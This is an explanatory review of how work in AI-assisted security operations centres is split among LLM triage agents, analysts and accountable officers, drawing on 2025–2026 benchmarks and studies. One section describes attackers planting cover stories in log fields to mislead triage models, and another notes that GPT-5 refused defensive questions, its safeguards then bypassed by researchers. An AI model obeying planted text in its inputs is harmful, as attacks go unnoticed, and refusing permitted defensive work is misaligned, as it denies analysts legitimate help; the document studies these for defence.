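# Human oversight in AI-assisted security operations: how work is divided among automated triage, analysts and accountable senior officers

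## How a security operations centre works and what the three layers are

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Medium-sized and large companies, government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure either run their own SOC or use a contractor's. Software has long raised the warnings while people decided what they meant, but organisations now give some of those decisions to artificial intelligence. This includes older machine learning, which scores a warning by its similarity to past ones, and large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, which can process the records related to a warning and write a conclusion. Analysts handle cases that are doubtful or where the response would disrupt the business, and a senior officer sets the limits and is accountable for the results. Whether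 people still control the outcome depends on which decisions are passed to them, and on how much evidence and time they have to make them.

### From log entry to recovery

The work begins with logs, the time-stamped records of sign-ins, file transfers and other activity on computers, firewalls and cloud services. According to Hubbard's *The Augmented Analyst*, every SOC collects this data, detects threats in it, triages the alerts, investigates the ones that matter and responds to real threats. An alert is a notice from a detection tool that some activity may be malicious. Triage is the first sorting of alerts into those to close and those to investigate.

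*From Hype to ROI* (Casoria, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) describes further stages of the cycle, using the incident-handling guidance of NIST, the US standards institute. Investigators establish how far an attack has reached and what caused it, and write up their findings. Containment then limits the attack, for instance by isolating a computer or disabling an account. Eradication removes the attacker's tools and access, and recovery returns the systems to normal use. If new evidence emerges during these later stages, the team returns to analysis. In principle an incident response team separate from the operations centre handles the response, though most organisations combine the two.

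Suppose that at 02:10 a payroll administrator's account signs in from a new country and starts a bulk download. The sign-in and the download each leave a log entry, and a detection rule that compares them with the account's history raises an alert. Triage determines whether the alert needs investigation. An administrator finishing the pay run from a hotel abroad would leave the same two log entries as a thief with her password, so investigation means finding out whether she is travelling, whether she passed the second sign-in check on her phone, whether a pay run is due and whether anyone has tried other accounts from the same network address. If the answers suggest an intruder, containment means ending the session and disabling the account. The centre then issues new credentials, searches for anything the intruder left behind, counts the records taken and restores the administrator's access.

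Analysts do this work through a handful of tools:

- A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers logs from across the organisation and raises alerts when they match a rule.
- Endpoint detection and response software, EDR, records activity on individual computers and can cut one off from the network.
- A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, which are scripted sequences of steps such as looking up an address, opening a ticket and blocking a sender.

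Most SOCs act on alerts from such tools, and nearly as many act on reports from ordinary staff. Crowley (2026), in *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*, asked security staff what triggers a response from their team. Of the respondents, 86% named endpoint security alerts, 78% automated SIEM alerts, 77% reports from users and 63% evidence from proactive hunting. Respondents could choose several answers, so the figures don't show how many cases each trigger produces.

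Very few alerts turn out to be attacks. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, cite measurements from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. SOCs accept this because less sensitive rules would miss more attacks. However, checking the harmless alerts takes up analysts' time, and analysts who see thousands of them start skimming.

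### Tiers of staff

SOCs have traditionally handled the load by ranking their analysts in tiers. In the usual scheme, described by Ndichu and colleagues, tier 1 analysts do the initial triage, tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for threats. Casoria and colleagues put tier 1 analysts, who follow written playbooks, at up to two years' experience, tier 2 at three to five years and tier 3 at six or more. They note that the scheme comes from practice, vendors' documentation and job descriptions, and that no formal standard prescribes it.

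A SOC manager runs the team. Above the manager is usually a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive responsible for the whole organisation's security. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, including analysts, engineers, managers and CISOs. The paper describes the task of the manager or CISO as keeping daily operations in line with the organisation's risk profile and regulatory duties.

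A case can move up this ladder for two reasons. Casoria and colleagues take the distinction from ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on running IT services. Functional escalation sends work to someone with the necessary skill or system knowledge, while hierarchical escalation sends it to someone with the necessary seniority or authority. In the payroll case, a tier 1 analyst who cannot make sense of the cloud logs needs functional escalation. An analyst who understands the logs but would have to lock the payroll office out of its own system on the eve of payday needs hierarchical escalation, because technical skill does not give that analyst the authority to decide.

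The cost model in *From Hype to ROI* estimates how work is divided among the analyst tiers. Casoria and colleagues assume 1,000 alerts a day, of which playbooks and automatic lookups dispose of all but 208 before an analyst takes over. They assume that a low-severity alert then takes 10 minutes of work, a medium one 30 and a high one 60, and that tier 1 does most of the low-severity work, half of the medium and a tenth of the high. On those inputs, tier 1 accounts for about half of all analyst time and tier 3 for well under a tenth. The inputs come from the team's own experience and were reviewed by senior practitioners, but nobody has measured them across SOCs. Still, the model reflects how software was disposing of alerts with little human attention before LLMs arrived. Tier 1's share of the work also explains why an organisation that wants to save analysts' time looks there first.

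LLMs change the kind of judgement that software can attempt. Someone has to write a playbook step by step, so it covers only what its writer foresaw. Albanese, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Driven Human-Machine Co-Teaming for Adaptive and Agile Cyber Security Operation Centers*, argue that fixed rules can rarely capture how analysts connect pieces of evidence, and that LLMs could learn this unwritten knowledge from examples.

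### The three layers

The AI-era design gives most tier 1 work to software. The software collects the context of each alert, merges duplicates, closes what it classes as harmless and passes on the rest with a draft explanation. It also carries out some containment where the organisation permits it. Analysts handle the doubtful cases and those where the response would itself do damage. The accountable officer is the named senior person, often the CISO, who has authority over the operation and must answer for its results. This officer decides in advance what the software may do without approval and which decisions to withhold from it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) calls the advance permission an action envelope, meaning a bounded class of actions that an accountable person authorises the machine to take at speed.

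The three layers divide decisions by who has the right to make them, whereas the older tiers sort cases mainly by difficulty. A technically simple case can therefore still require the senior officer's decision if the remedy would stop the company from paying its staff.

On the night of the payroll alert, the software would gather the account's sign-in history, device and recent activity, find nothing to explain the sign-in from a new country, and send the case to the analyst on duty. The analyst would try to phone the administrator, check the download against the payroll calendar, and decide whether to disable the account. The accountable officer would already have decided what the software and the night shift may do to a payroll account, and would get a call only if stopping the attack meant shutting down the payroll system.

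According to CXO Insight ME, 82% of SOCs in the SANS Institute's 2025 survey reported that they operate around the clock. Crowley notes that organisations often pay a contractor to keep watch at night and at weekends, or to sort all alerts first and pass the serious ones to the organisation's own analysts. A contractor's analyst can read the logs as well as an in-house analyst but may not know, for example, that the administrator went on holiday on Friday.

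That knowledge is a large part of why analysts remain in the design. Albanese and colleagues list what an analyst weighs before acting on an alert: which assets the business depends on, who its users are, which compliance rules apply to it, and even the political or economic situation of its country. They argue that mainstream security tools often fail to connect this information. Their proposal gives AI a smaller role than the three-layer design does. An LLM works as an apprentice that suggests lines of investigation and supplies evidence, and the analyst checks its output. The SIEM and SOAR tools stay in place, and the arrangement does not require the software to close alerts on its own.

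Ghanem divides the human side more finely, into three roles. An operator approves or performs individual actions. A supervisor watches the automated actions, can stop them and audits a sample afterwards. An accountable owner sets policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for outcomes at every level of automation. In a SOC, the analysts and their manager would fill the roles of operator and supervisor, and the accountable officer would be the owner. Separating operator from supervisor is useful because an operator needs time to examine one case in depth, while a supervisor needs to follow the whole stream. An analyst who has to do both jobs on a night shift probably can't do either properly.

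### In, on and out of the loop

Ghanem believes most disputes about human oversight arise because people confuse approving each action with supervising actions that a person has authorised in advance. Disabling the payroll administrator's account illustrates the difference.

With a person in the loop, the software assembles the evidence and prepares the command to disable the account. The account stays active until an analyst approves the command, and the download continues while the analyst reads. Ghanem adds that the approver must see the evidence and must form a judgement before seeing the machine's recommendation, a condition many working definitions leave out.

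With a person on the loop, the accountable officer authorises the software in advance to disable accounts under stated conditions, such as a sign-in from a new country followed by a bulk download. The officer might also require the software to restore the account after an hour unless an analyst extends the block. If the software disables an account at 02:11, an analyst who is watching can reverse the action at once, and someone later reviews a sample of such actions.

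When humans are out of the loop, the software disables the account and people learn of it afterwards or not at all. The administrator may be the first to notice, in the morning, when she cannot sign in.

The consequences of a mistake differ under these arrangements. If the system has to wait for approval, data can be lost when the alert is real and the analyst is busy. If it can act within set limits, it can wrongly disrupt an innocent administrator's work for an hour. If nobody is monitoring it, the same disruption lasts until she complains and somebody finds the cause.

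The terms describe how a particular action is handled, not a SOC as a whole. The same team can keep a person in the loop for disabling accounts and have nobody in the loop for closing alerts. The second arrangement attracts less notice because a user whose account is wrongly disabled calls to complain, but when software wrongly closes the payroll alert as harmless, the download finishes and nobody reports a problem. A policy that requires human approval for every containment action can therefore still leave the most consequential judgement, that nothing is wrong, entirely to the software.

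Papers use these terms differently. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) applies them to grades of staff, with tier 2 analysts on the loop and tier 3 analysts out of it, where they hunt for threats and oversee the AI. In Ghanem's usage, "out of the loop" would mean that no person supervises the action as it happens. "Tier" can mean a grade of staff or a class of action. Casoria and colleagues use "L2" for an analyst with three to five years' experience, while Ghanem uses it for the level of autonomy at which a person must approve each action. A rule that lets "tier 1" run unattended could therefore grant very different permissions, either replacing the junior analysts with software or letting the least risky actions run without approval.

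### How many alerts there are, and how far SOCs use AI

Nobody has a neutral count of alerts. Casoria and colleagues found no standard benchmark, and the volumes they gathered range from a few hundred a day to well over ten thousand. Most of the recent figures come from companies that sell AI to SOCs. Prophet Security published one set in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, with further results in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026). The research firm Ponemon Institute ran another survey for the AI company Crogl, and CIO Dive summarised the results. Vectra AI, which sells AI-based threat detection, published a third, covered in TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026).

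| Source | Company behind the survey | Respondents | Alerts per day | Alerts left uninvestigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Security; Expert Insights | Prophet Security, seller of AI tools for SOCs | 250 | median about 100; mean near 1,000 | 28% |
| CIO Dive | Crogl, seller of AI for SOCs | 649 | mean 4,330 | 63% |
| TechIntelPro | Vectra AI, seller of AI threat detection | 1,450 | mean 2,992 | 63% |

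The median in the top row is the most informative number here, because a few very large organisations can pull the mean far above what most SOCs see. In Prophet's results, the mean is about ten times the median. Prophet sells relief from alerts and so has little reason to publish a low figure, which makes the median of 100 somewhat more believable. Large environments do face far more alerts, and 27% of Prophet's respondents receive 500 or more a day. Casoria and colleagues appear to have misread the mean when they write that the largest environments approach 1,000, since the largest must be well above the mean.

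Surveys may also count alerts at different points in the pipeline. Some may count every raw alert from a detection tool, while others count only those that reach an analyst after filtering. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on an LLM-based investigation tool, reports operational data from one SOC instead of survey answers. Hundreds of high-priority alerts a day still needed manual investigation there after filtering and the removal of duplicates, and analysts spent 10 to 20 minutes on each. These figures come from a single SOC, but they do measure work that reaches people. The shares of uninvestigated alerts in the table are similarly hard to compare, because one survey might count an alert that software closed without human review as investigated, while another might count it as ignored. This difference will matter more as SOCs automate more of their work.

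The SANS Institute is a better source on the use of AI than the vendors, but it also has a commercial interest. It sells security training, vendors sponsor its surveys, and its reports tend to conclude that staff need more training. Of the 444 people who answered Crowley's survey, 79% use AI or machine-learning tools in the SOC, 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The three-layer design requires a defined workflow, because without one nobody has set limits on what the machine may do. At most 36% could therefore have the design, and the true share may be lower because a tool inside a workflow may only summarise tickets. The SANS Institute (2026) similarly reports, from a separate survey of 536 practitioners, that 27% call their AI deployment mature production, while most are still piloting AI or using it in a supporting role.

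Vendors' adoption figures vary more widely, mainly because their survey questions differ more. Expert Insights reports a figure of 96% from Prophet's survey, but that includes SOCs that are only evaluating AI. CIO Dive reports that 62% of organisations have adopted some form of AI in their security work. The figure closest to the first layer comes from Dropzone AI, which sells AI tools for SOCs. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports that 39% of Dropzone's respondents use AI for autonomous investigations. This is close to SANS's 36%, although the two surveys measured different things.

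Practitioners would leave less of the work to AI than the three-layer design does. Most of those Thurner and colleagues interviewed value LLMs for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat intelligence, but a majority reject them for detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so the earliest concern models that vendors have since replaced. Their reasons may still apply to newer models, because the interviewees blamed the limits less on the LLMs than on the readiness of their own SOCs and people's tendency to rely too much on the output. They expected to adopt the tools anyway, because competitive pressure left them few alternatives.

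## Automated triage: what the machine decides and where it fails

### The steps of a triage agent

A triage agent is a program that uses an LLM to search the SOC's records and to choose each search in light of the last result. Given the payroll alert from 02:10, it would work roughly as follows:

1. It receives the alert, which names the account, the time, the rule that fired and a severity score.
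2. It gathers context, such as who owns the account, what her job is, and which devices and countries she usually signs in from.
3. It forms a hypothesis, for example that someone has stolen her password.
4. It queries more records to test the hypothesis. A run of failed sign-ins just before the successful one would support it, and a similar download before every pay run would count against it.
5. It gives a verdict of harmless or suspicious, with reasons and often a confidence score.
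6. It closes the alert or escalates it to an analyst.

People choose what the agent may search and when it may close an alert. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested one agent whose model receives an alert with up to 25 of the events behind it and must name the events its verdict relies on. If the model returns "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the agent closes the alert. The model estimates this confidence itself, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that such verdicts are right 70% of the time.

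Other triage software classifies alerts without investigating them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a machine-learning system at Sophos, a security company that runs a SOC for many client organisations. AACT uses analysts' past decisions on similar alerts to predict what an analyst would do with a new one, and can close the alert if the predicted chance that an analyst would investigate it is low enough. Over six months of live use, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them, with a reported false-negative rate of 1.36%.

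Few systems have field results on this scale, but a closure counts as "correct" here if it agrees with the analysts. If analysts habitually dismiss the signs of some attack, AACT will learn to dismiss them too, and those closures won't count as errors. A low error rate can also add up to many alerts. In the data used to build AACT, analysts investigated about 13% of alerts. If that share held in live use, and if the 1.36% error rate is a share of those alerts, AACT closed more than 5,000 alerts that analysts would have investigated, though many may have been harmless.

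### Ranking, recommending and closing

Software can use its conclusions to rank alerts, to recommend a verdict or to close alerts. Only closing takes people out of the decision.

Ranking puts the most likely attacks at the top of the queue, and analysts work down from there. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Henze, 2026) tested one family of ranking methods on eight sets of alerts, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack ranks above a randomly chosen false alarm. A random order would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The better versions averaged 0.92, compared with 0.72 for sorting by the detection tool's severity labels. Analysts may still never reach the bottom of the queue, but the unread alerts stay there and a manager can count them.

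An agent that only recommends leaves the decision with an analyst, who can reject its verdict. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a simple LLM agent of this kind, which writes "escalate" or "close" with a rationale but can take only read-only actions. In a test, the agent scored perfectly, while a set of fixed rules caught 75% of attacks. The test had only six invented alerts, four of them attacks, so the agent caught one more attack than the rules.

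When software closes an alert, the records show a resolved case. Nobody has a reason to reopen it unless a missed attack surfaces elsewhere or the SOC reviews a sample of closed alerts.

### Why a missed attack and a false alarm need different treatment

Suppose a SOC receives 2,000 alerts a day, 20 of which come from attacks. Its triage software correctly classifies 95% of the attack alerts and 95% of the harmless ones, and it closes every alert it classifies as harmless.

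| | Attacks | Harmless alerts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for an analyst | 19 | 99 | 118 |
| Closed | 1 | 1,881 | 1,882 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

Analysts now review 118 alerts instead of 2,000, and more than 99.9% of the closures are correct, but the software still closes an alert about a real attack every day. The closure figure is high mainly because almost all the alerts were harmless. Software that closed all 2,000 without reading them would be correct for 99% of them, compared with 95% overall for the software in the example.

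Vendors publish such figures. Rapid7 (2025), which sells security software and monitoring, advertises "a 99.93% benign alert closure rate" for its triage tool. If that rate means the share of closures that are correct, the software in the example would score slightly higher, yet it misses one attack in 20. A buyer needs to know what share of attacks the tool closes as benign, which the advertised rate doesn't show.

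An attack share of 1% is also high. One large SOC measured 0.01%. At that share, the same software would handle one attack every five days, raise about 500 false alarms in that time, and wrongly close an attack about once every 100 days. When attacks are rare enough, even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms, a problem Ndichu and colleagues trace to the base-rate fallacy.

A false alarm takes some of an analyst's time but can be corrected, whereas a missed attack lets the intruder continue unnoticed. *REFINE* (2026), a paper on learning triage instructions from past cases, accounts for this difference by seeking the most accurate instructions among those that catch 100% of the attacks. Better accuracy on harmless alerts can therefore never make up for a missed attack. This order of priorities is sensible, though no finite test can guarantee that the same instructions will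 catch every future attack.

A SOC can act on the difference by making it harder for the software to close an alert than to escalate it. Suppose the SOC changes the settings so that the software catches 99% of attacks but correctly closes only 85% of harmless alerts. The software would then miss one attack every five days instead of one a day, and analysts would receive about 317 alerts a day instead of 118. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how many alerts the analysts can review properly.

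### What the 2026 benchmarks found

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) measures how often triage agents miss attacks and looks for the causes. Its benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded network activity through a working SIEM. The agent starts with a single alert and must search the SIEM for all other evidence. The test sample has 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack.

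The team compared five common ways of organising an LLM's work, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that newer models have since overtaken. The simplest approach makes up to three searches, then answers. Others search step by step, take a majority vote over three separate investigations, or review their own answers. The simplest did best but still missed 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the worst missed 70.2%.

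The agents were more likely to miss an attack when their searches found nothing. The step-by-step approach closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. An empty result may only mean that the agent searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine, but the agents tended to close the alert anyway. Closing is the right decision for a harmless alert, so this fault would be easy to overlook in a SOC where nearly every alert is harmless.

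Self-review didn't help. One approach corrected 16 wrong verdicts on review but made 79 right ones wrong, while another corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. Four of the five approaches also retrieved less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating it. Closing an alert should require more evidence, since an analyst will look again at an escalated one.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, which divides the work among separate LLM roles. An investigator gathers evidence and proposes a verdict. A challenger, who sees the evidence but not the investigator's reasoning, checks for contradictions and gaps. A judge makes the final decision or orders more searches. AIDA may close an alert only if it finds positive evidence of a harmless explanation or has searched thoroughly enough to justify closure, so a search that finds nothing isn't enough by itself.

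Under this stricter rule, the false-negative rate fell from 40.4% to 3.1%, or 7 of the 225 attack alerts. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the earlier approaches sent between 8.5% and 14.0%. About 95% of the alerts it escalated were attacks, so most of the analysts' extra work was on real attacks.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the closing rule. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator working alone caught 92.6% of the attacks, the same share as the full system. The challenger and judge mainly reduced false alarms. In the full test, the judge overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all on harmless alerts that the investigator wanted to escalate. The investigator's instructions already included warnings that a wrong closure does more harm than a wrong escalation and that missing corroboration proves little. The team had also adjusted the instructions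 using 170 other alerts from the same recording. Better instructions, partly fitted to this kind of alert, may therefore explain much of the improvement.

The sample also covered a narrow range of attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from an intruder scanning a website for hidden pages or for weaknesses in WordPress, its publishing software. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts from an intruder gaining higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the four misses are a reason not to treat 3.1% as AIDA's miss rate for serious intrusions. On a second recording with a wider range of attacks and 337 alerts, it missed one attack alert in 20.

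*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on an easier task, using SIABENCH. The team ran standard detection tools over two public collections of network traffic and asked LLM agents whether each resulting alert was real. One set had 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts, and the other had 5 attacks and 30 harmless alerts.

| Model | Attacks caught, larger set | Harmless alerts recognised, larger set | Attacks caught, smaller set | Harmless alerts recognised, smaller set |
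|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 27 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 4 of 5 | 14 of 30 |

GPT-5 reached 97.1% accuracy on the smaller set but missed one of the five attacks. With so few attacks, the result is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 38% to 96%, which is too wide a range to tell a good triage agent from a dangerous one.

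The agents in SIABENCH received the recorded traffic for each alert, whereas those in ALERT-BENCH had to find their own evidence. That may account for part of the gap between the two benchmarks, although the models and attacks also differ. GPT-5's safeguards flagged the defensive questions as policy violations, and Jajodia and colleagues had to bypass them to finish the test. A SOC that depends on such a model needs a rule for alerts the model refuses to analyse, and the safe rule is to escalate them.

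### What replayed data cannot show about a live SOC

Attacks are far more common in the benchmarks than in real queues, making up 18% of the ALERT-BENCH sample and half of the larger SIABENCH set. AIDA wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts. Nobody has shown that its error rates would carry over to the SOC with 2,000 alerts a day, but if they did, it would escalate about 19 attacks and 23 harmless alerts daily and wrongly close roughly two attacks every three days.

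A recording also lacks analysts' local knowledge, such as who is on holiday or whether the IT department had planned maintenance that night. Tsegai and colleagues accept that some alerts stay ambiguous without such information, and suggest connecting the agent to change records and lists of account roles. Unlike a live SOC, the recording has an answer key, so researchers running a benchmark find out within minutes when an agent wrongly closes an alert.

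Results can also fall sharply on unfamiliar attacks and real logs. Canale built a simulated company network and a full detection system ending in an LLM. The system caught 61% of attacks at about six false alarms a day, but only 17% of attacks whose types Canale had left out when tuning it. On real sign-in logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the detection methods found the activity of a hired attack team only once when limited to ten false alarms a day. The simulation's record-keeping is ideal, as Canale acknowledges, so its results are a best case.

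Replay tests are still useful for rejecting weak tools with little effort. De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun (2026), in *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations*, treat them as early evidence, to be followed by exercises with friendly attackers, shadow mode and limited production use. In shadow mode, the software gives verdicts on live alerts while analysts still decide every case, so a SOC can compare the two before it lets the software close any alerts. Few published systems have reached that stage. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of alert screening and classed only a small subset as field evidence.

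### Attackers shape the evidence

Most of these error rates come from recorded attacks by people who weren't trying to fool a triage agent, but a real intruder may well try. De La Cruz and colleagues point out that intruders choose some of the text in the SOC's records, such as command lines, web addresses, file names and email subjects, and argue that software should treat it as evidence and never as instructions. This is hard to guarantee with an LLM, because it receives both as text.

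Canale tested a model told to distrust every field. Even without manipulation, it removed about 90% of the false alarms it saw, but also 31% to 44% of the attack cases. It removed more attack cases when the fields under the attacker's control contained innocent-sounding cover stories. Canale then added a fixed policy that let the model close only lower-risk alerts, and only at a confidence of 0.9 or more. This recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but cover stories adapted to the defence still worked.

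A better arrangement was to decide in advance which alerts the model may judge. In Canale's final design, ordinary software scores the risk of each alert and sends the high-risk ones straight to an analyst. In the main test, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model answered. The model closed none of the remaining 25 attacks, and an attacker who adapted to the system failed in all seven attempts. But on three freshly generated networks, the model closed four attacks. These numbers are small, and the policy guarantees analyst review only for attacks that the software scores as high-risk. Text in a log cannot keep those attacks from an analyst by misleading the model, because the model does not decide what happens to them.

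Further training isn't a dependable remedy. Canale trained a small triage model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model closed 36% of alerts from unfamiliar attack types before training, and between 43% and 86% after training in all six runs.

A low miss rate is also less reassuring when intruders can adapt. In the 2,000-alert example, the software misses 5% of attacks overall, but an intruder who finds a kind of activity that it closes can keep using it, and the miss rate for that intruder is close to 100%. Intruders who leave few traces have a further advantage when agents treat a search that finds nothing as a sign that nothing is wrong.

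### Volume, speed and consistency

Vendors and researchers justify automated triage by arguing that there are too many alerts for people to handle, and that software is faster and treats similar cases the same way.

Alert volume is a sound argument for automated triage in some organisations. *Carbon Filter* (2025), a paper on a triage system already in commercial use, reports that a single customer of an endpoint security product can face tens of millions of alerts a day, more than any team could read. It also reports that the system cuts false alerts by more than 82%. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the retailer Target as an example of real warnings being lost among unimportant alerts. The argument is much weaker for the median SOC in Prophet Security's survey, which receives about 100 alerts a day.

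High alert volume alone also does not justify letting an LLM close alerts. Teams can group related alerts so that an analyst judges them together, an approach that *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) develops. They can also tune their detection rules. In Canale's simulation of one set of rules, suppressing those that kept firing on normal activity cut false alarms from 4,310 to 62 a day, but it also reduced the share of attacks caught from 69% to 60%. A fair test therefore compares an LLM with well-tuned rules rather than with a hypothetical analyst who reads every alert.

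Automated triage is much faster than manual triage. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, whereas analysts in the SOC behind *SherAgent* spent 10 to 20 minutes on each. The SOC gets most of this benefit even if the agent only investigates and hands over its findings. Letting the agent close alerts as well saves the analyst's remaining time on harmless ones, but does not speed up the response to an attack, which still has to wait for someone to act on it. *CORTEX* cites an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach, which faster triage can shorten only when it recognises the attack.

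The evidence for consistency is the weakest. Jajodia and colleagues ran two models three times on the same investigations, with settings meant to make the output repeatable, but the results still varied, especially for GPT-4o on harder tasks. Changing the agent's method or model has a larger effect. The five approaches in ALERT-BENCH used the same model and tools, yet only 32 of the 225 attack alerts were caught by all five. AIDA caught 93% of attacks with one small open model and 9% with another. When a vendor updates the model, the triage system may in effect be a new one, so the SOC should test it again before letting it close alerts.

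Analysts are inconsistent too, and Ndichu and colleagues describe how an analyst's judgement can worsen over a long shift. But analysts tend to make different mistakes, so one may notice an attack that another skims past. Software that consistently fails to recognise a type of attack will miss it on every shift and at every client that uses the software.

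## The analyst layer: what human review adds

An analyst's time costs far more per alert than software does, so an organisation that keeps analysts needs to know what they contribute. Supporters of human review claim that analysts have three advantages. First, they know the organisation, so they can recognise activity that would look suspicious elsewhere but is normal there. Second, they make different mistakes from the machine, so they can catch what it misses. Third, they can question how a case is framed. In the payroll case, for instance, the alert is about whether the administrator or a thief made the download, while an analyst might ask why one account can download every salary record.

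To measure what human review adds, researchers would need to compare analysts using AI with the AI alone. Most studies instead compare analysts with and without AI, which measures what the AI adds to the analyst. Analysts with AI can outperform those without it and still do worse than the AI alone. In a randomised trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 92%.

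### Knowledge of the organisation

The best evidence that analysts add local knowledge comes from Thurner and colleagues' interviews with 25 practitioners. One SOC manager described an LLM that kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Anyone who knows the backup schedule can dismiss that alert in seconds. An analyst who had tried LLM-based triage found the output too generic for customers' particular systems, and an engineer who had used an LLM to write detection rules said it mixed things up because it lacked information about the products.

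However, a backup schedule is just a file, and once the SOC connects it to the software, the analyst has no advantage on that alert. About half of the interviewees attributed the models' unreliable output to missing context, which one engineer blamed on "the inability of the SOC to feed the LLM with the correct data". Another said that many customers' security products work badly together, which makes it hard to give an LLM access to their data. Part of the analysts' advantage therefore comes from poor integration and will shrink where SOCs improve it.

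The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees told Thurner and colleagues that the company already uses an LLM-based application to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, in which one account signs in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time. The payroll alert closely resembles these.

Analysts' advantage over software is most likely to last where it depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. An analyst can phone the payroll administrator, ask about the pay run and notice that the question puzzles her. Software could send her a message, but an intruder who controls her account might answer it.

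The interviews show that local knowledge sometimes decides a case, but not how often. The participants were volunteers with an interest in LLMs, and they were describing the value of their own profession. Thurner and colleagues also caution that the participants are experts in security rather than LLMs, and may blame missing context for failures that have other causes.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

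In *Beyond the Hype* (2025), the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, measured how much an AI platform from the vendor Dropzone AI helps analysts. According to its announcement of the results (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025), the Alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying SOC experience to work with or without the platform. Each person investigated two simulated alerts that already needed an analyst's attention, one about a cloud storage bucket and one about failed sign-ins. The assisted analysts finished 45% faster on the storage alert and 61% faster on the sign-in alert.

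The gain in accuracy is less clear. The Alliance reports that assisted analysts were 22% more accurate on the storage alert and 29% more accurate on the sign-in alert. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives accuracies of 97% with assistance and 86% without on the storage alert, and 85% and 81% on the sign-in alert, which would be relative gains of only about 13% and 5%. The answers may have been scored differently for the two sets of figures, but neither source explains the difference.

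The platform also seemed to help analysts stay thorough. From the first investigation to the second, completeness fell by 29% among unassisted analysts and by 16% among assisted ones. Fatigue is one possible reason for the declines, though the second alert may also have been harder to investigate fully.

Dropzone is a corporate member of the Alliance and supported the project, although the Alliance states that the company had no influence on the content. A more basic limitation is that neither account includes how accurate the platform was on its own, or what analysts did when it was wrong. The study supports the claim that AI help makes analysts faster, but it can't show whether they improved on the platform's answers.

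Virtualization Review also reports that both groups rated their confidence at an average of 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4, and treats this as a sign that assisted analysts weren't relying too much on the tool. The averages can't show this, because they don't reveal whether assisted analysts who answered wrongly were less confident than those who answered correctly.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested what analysts do when an AI agent is wrong. Bono works at Microsoft, and the trial tested Microsoft's own product, which judges emails that employees have reported as possible phishing. Phishing emails try to trick the reader into giving away a password or opening a harmful file. Most reported emails are harmless. Expert graders found that 11 of 93 emails, chosen at random from those Microsoft employees had reported, were malicious.

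The participants were 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- The control group, with 52 analysts, received emails in random order and no AI help.
- The aware group, with 56, saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and the emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first.
- The blind group, with 59, received emails in the same kind of order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had arranged them.

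Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, using screenshots, the email's text, a list of its links and cleaned copies of its attachments. They couldn't change an answer once they had given it. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy. They earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, because a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm.

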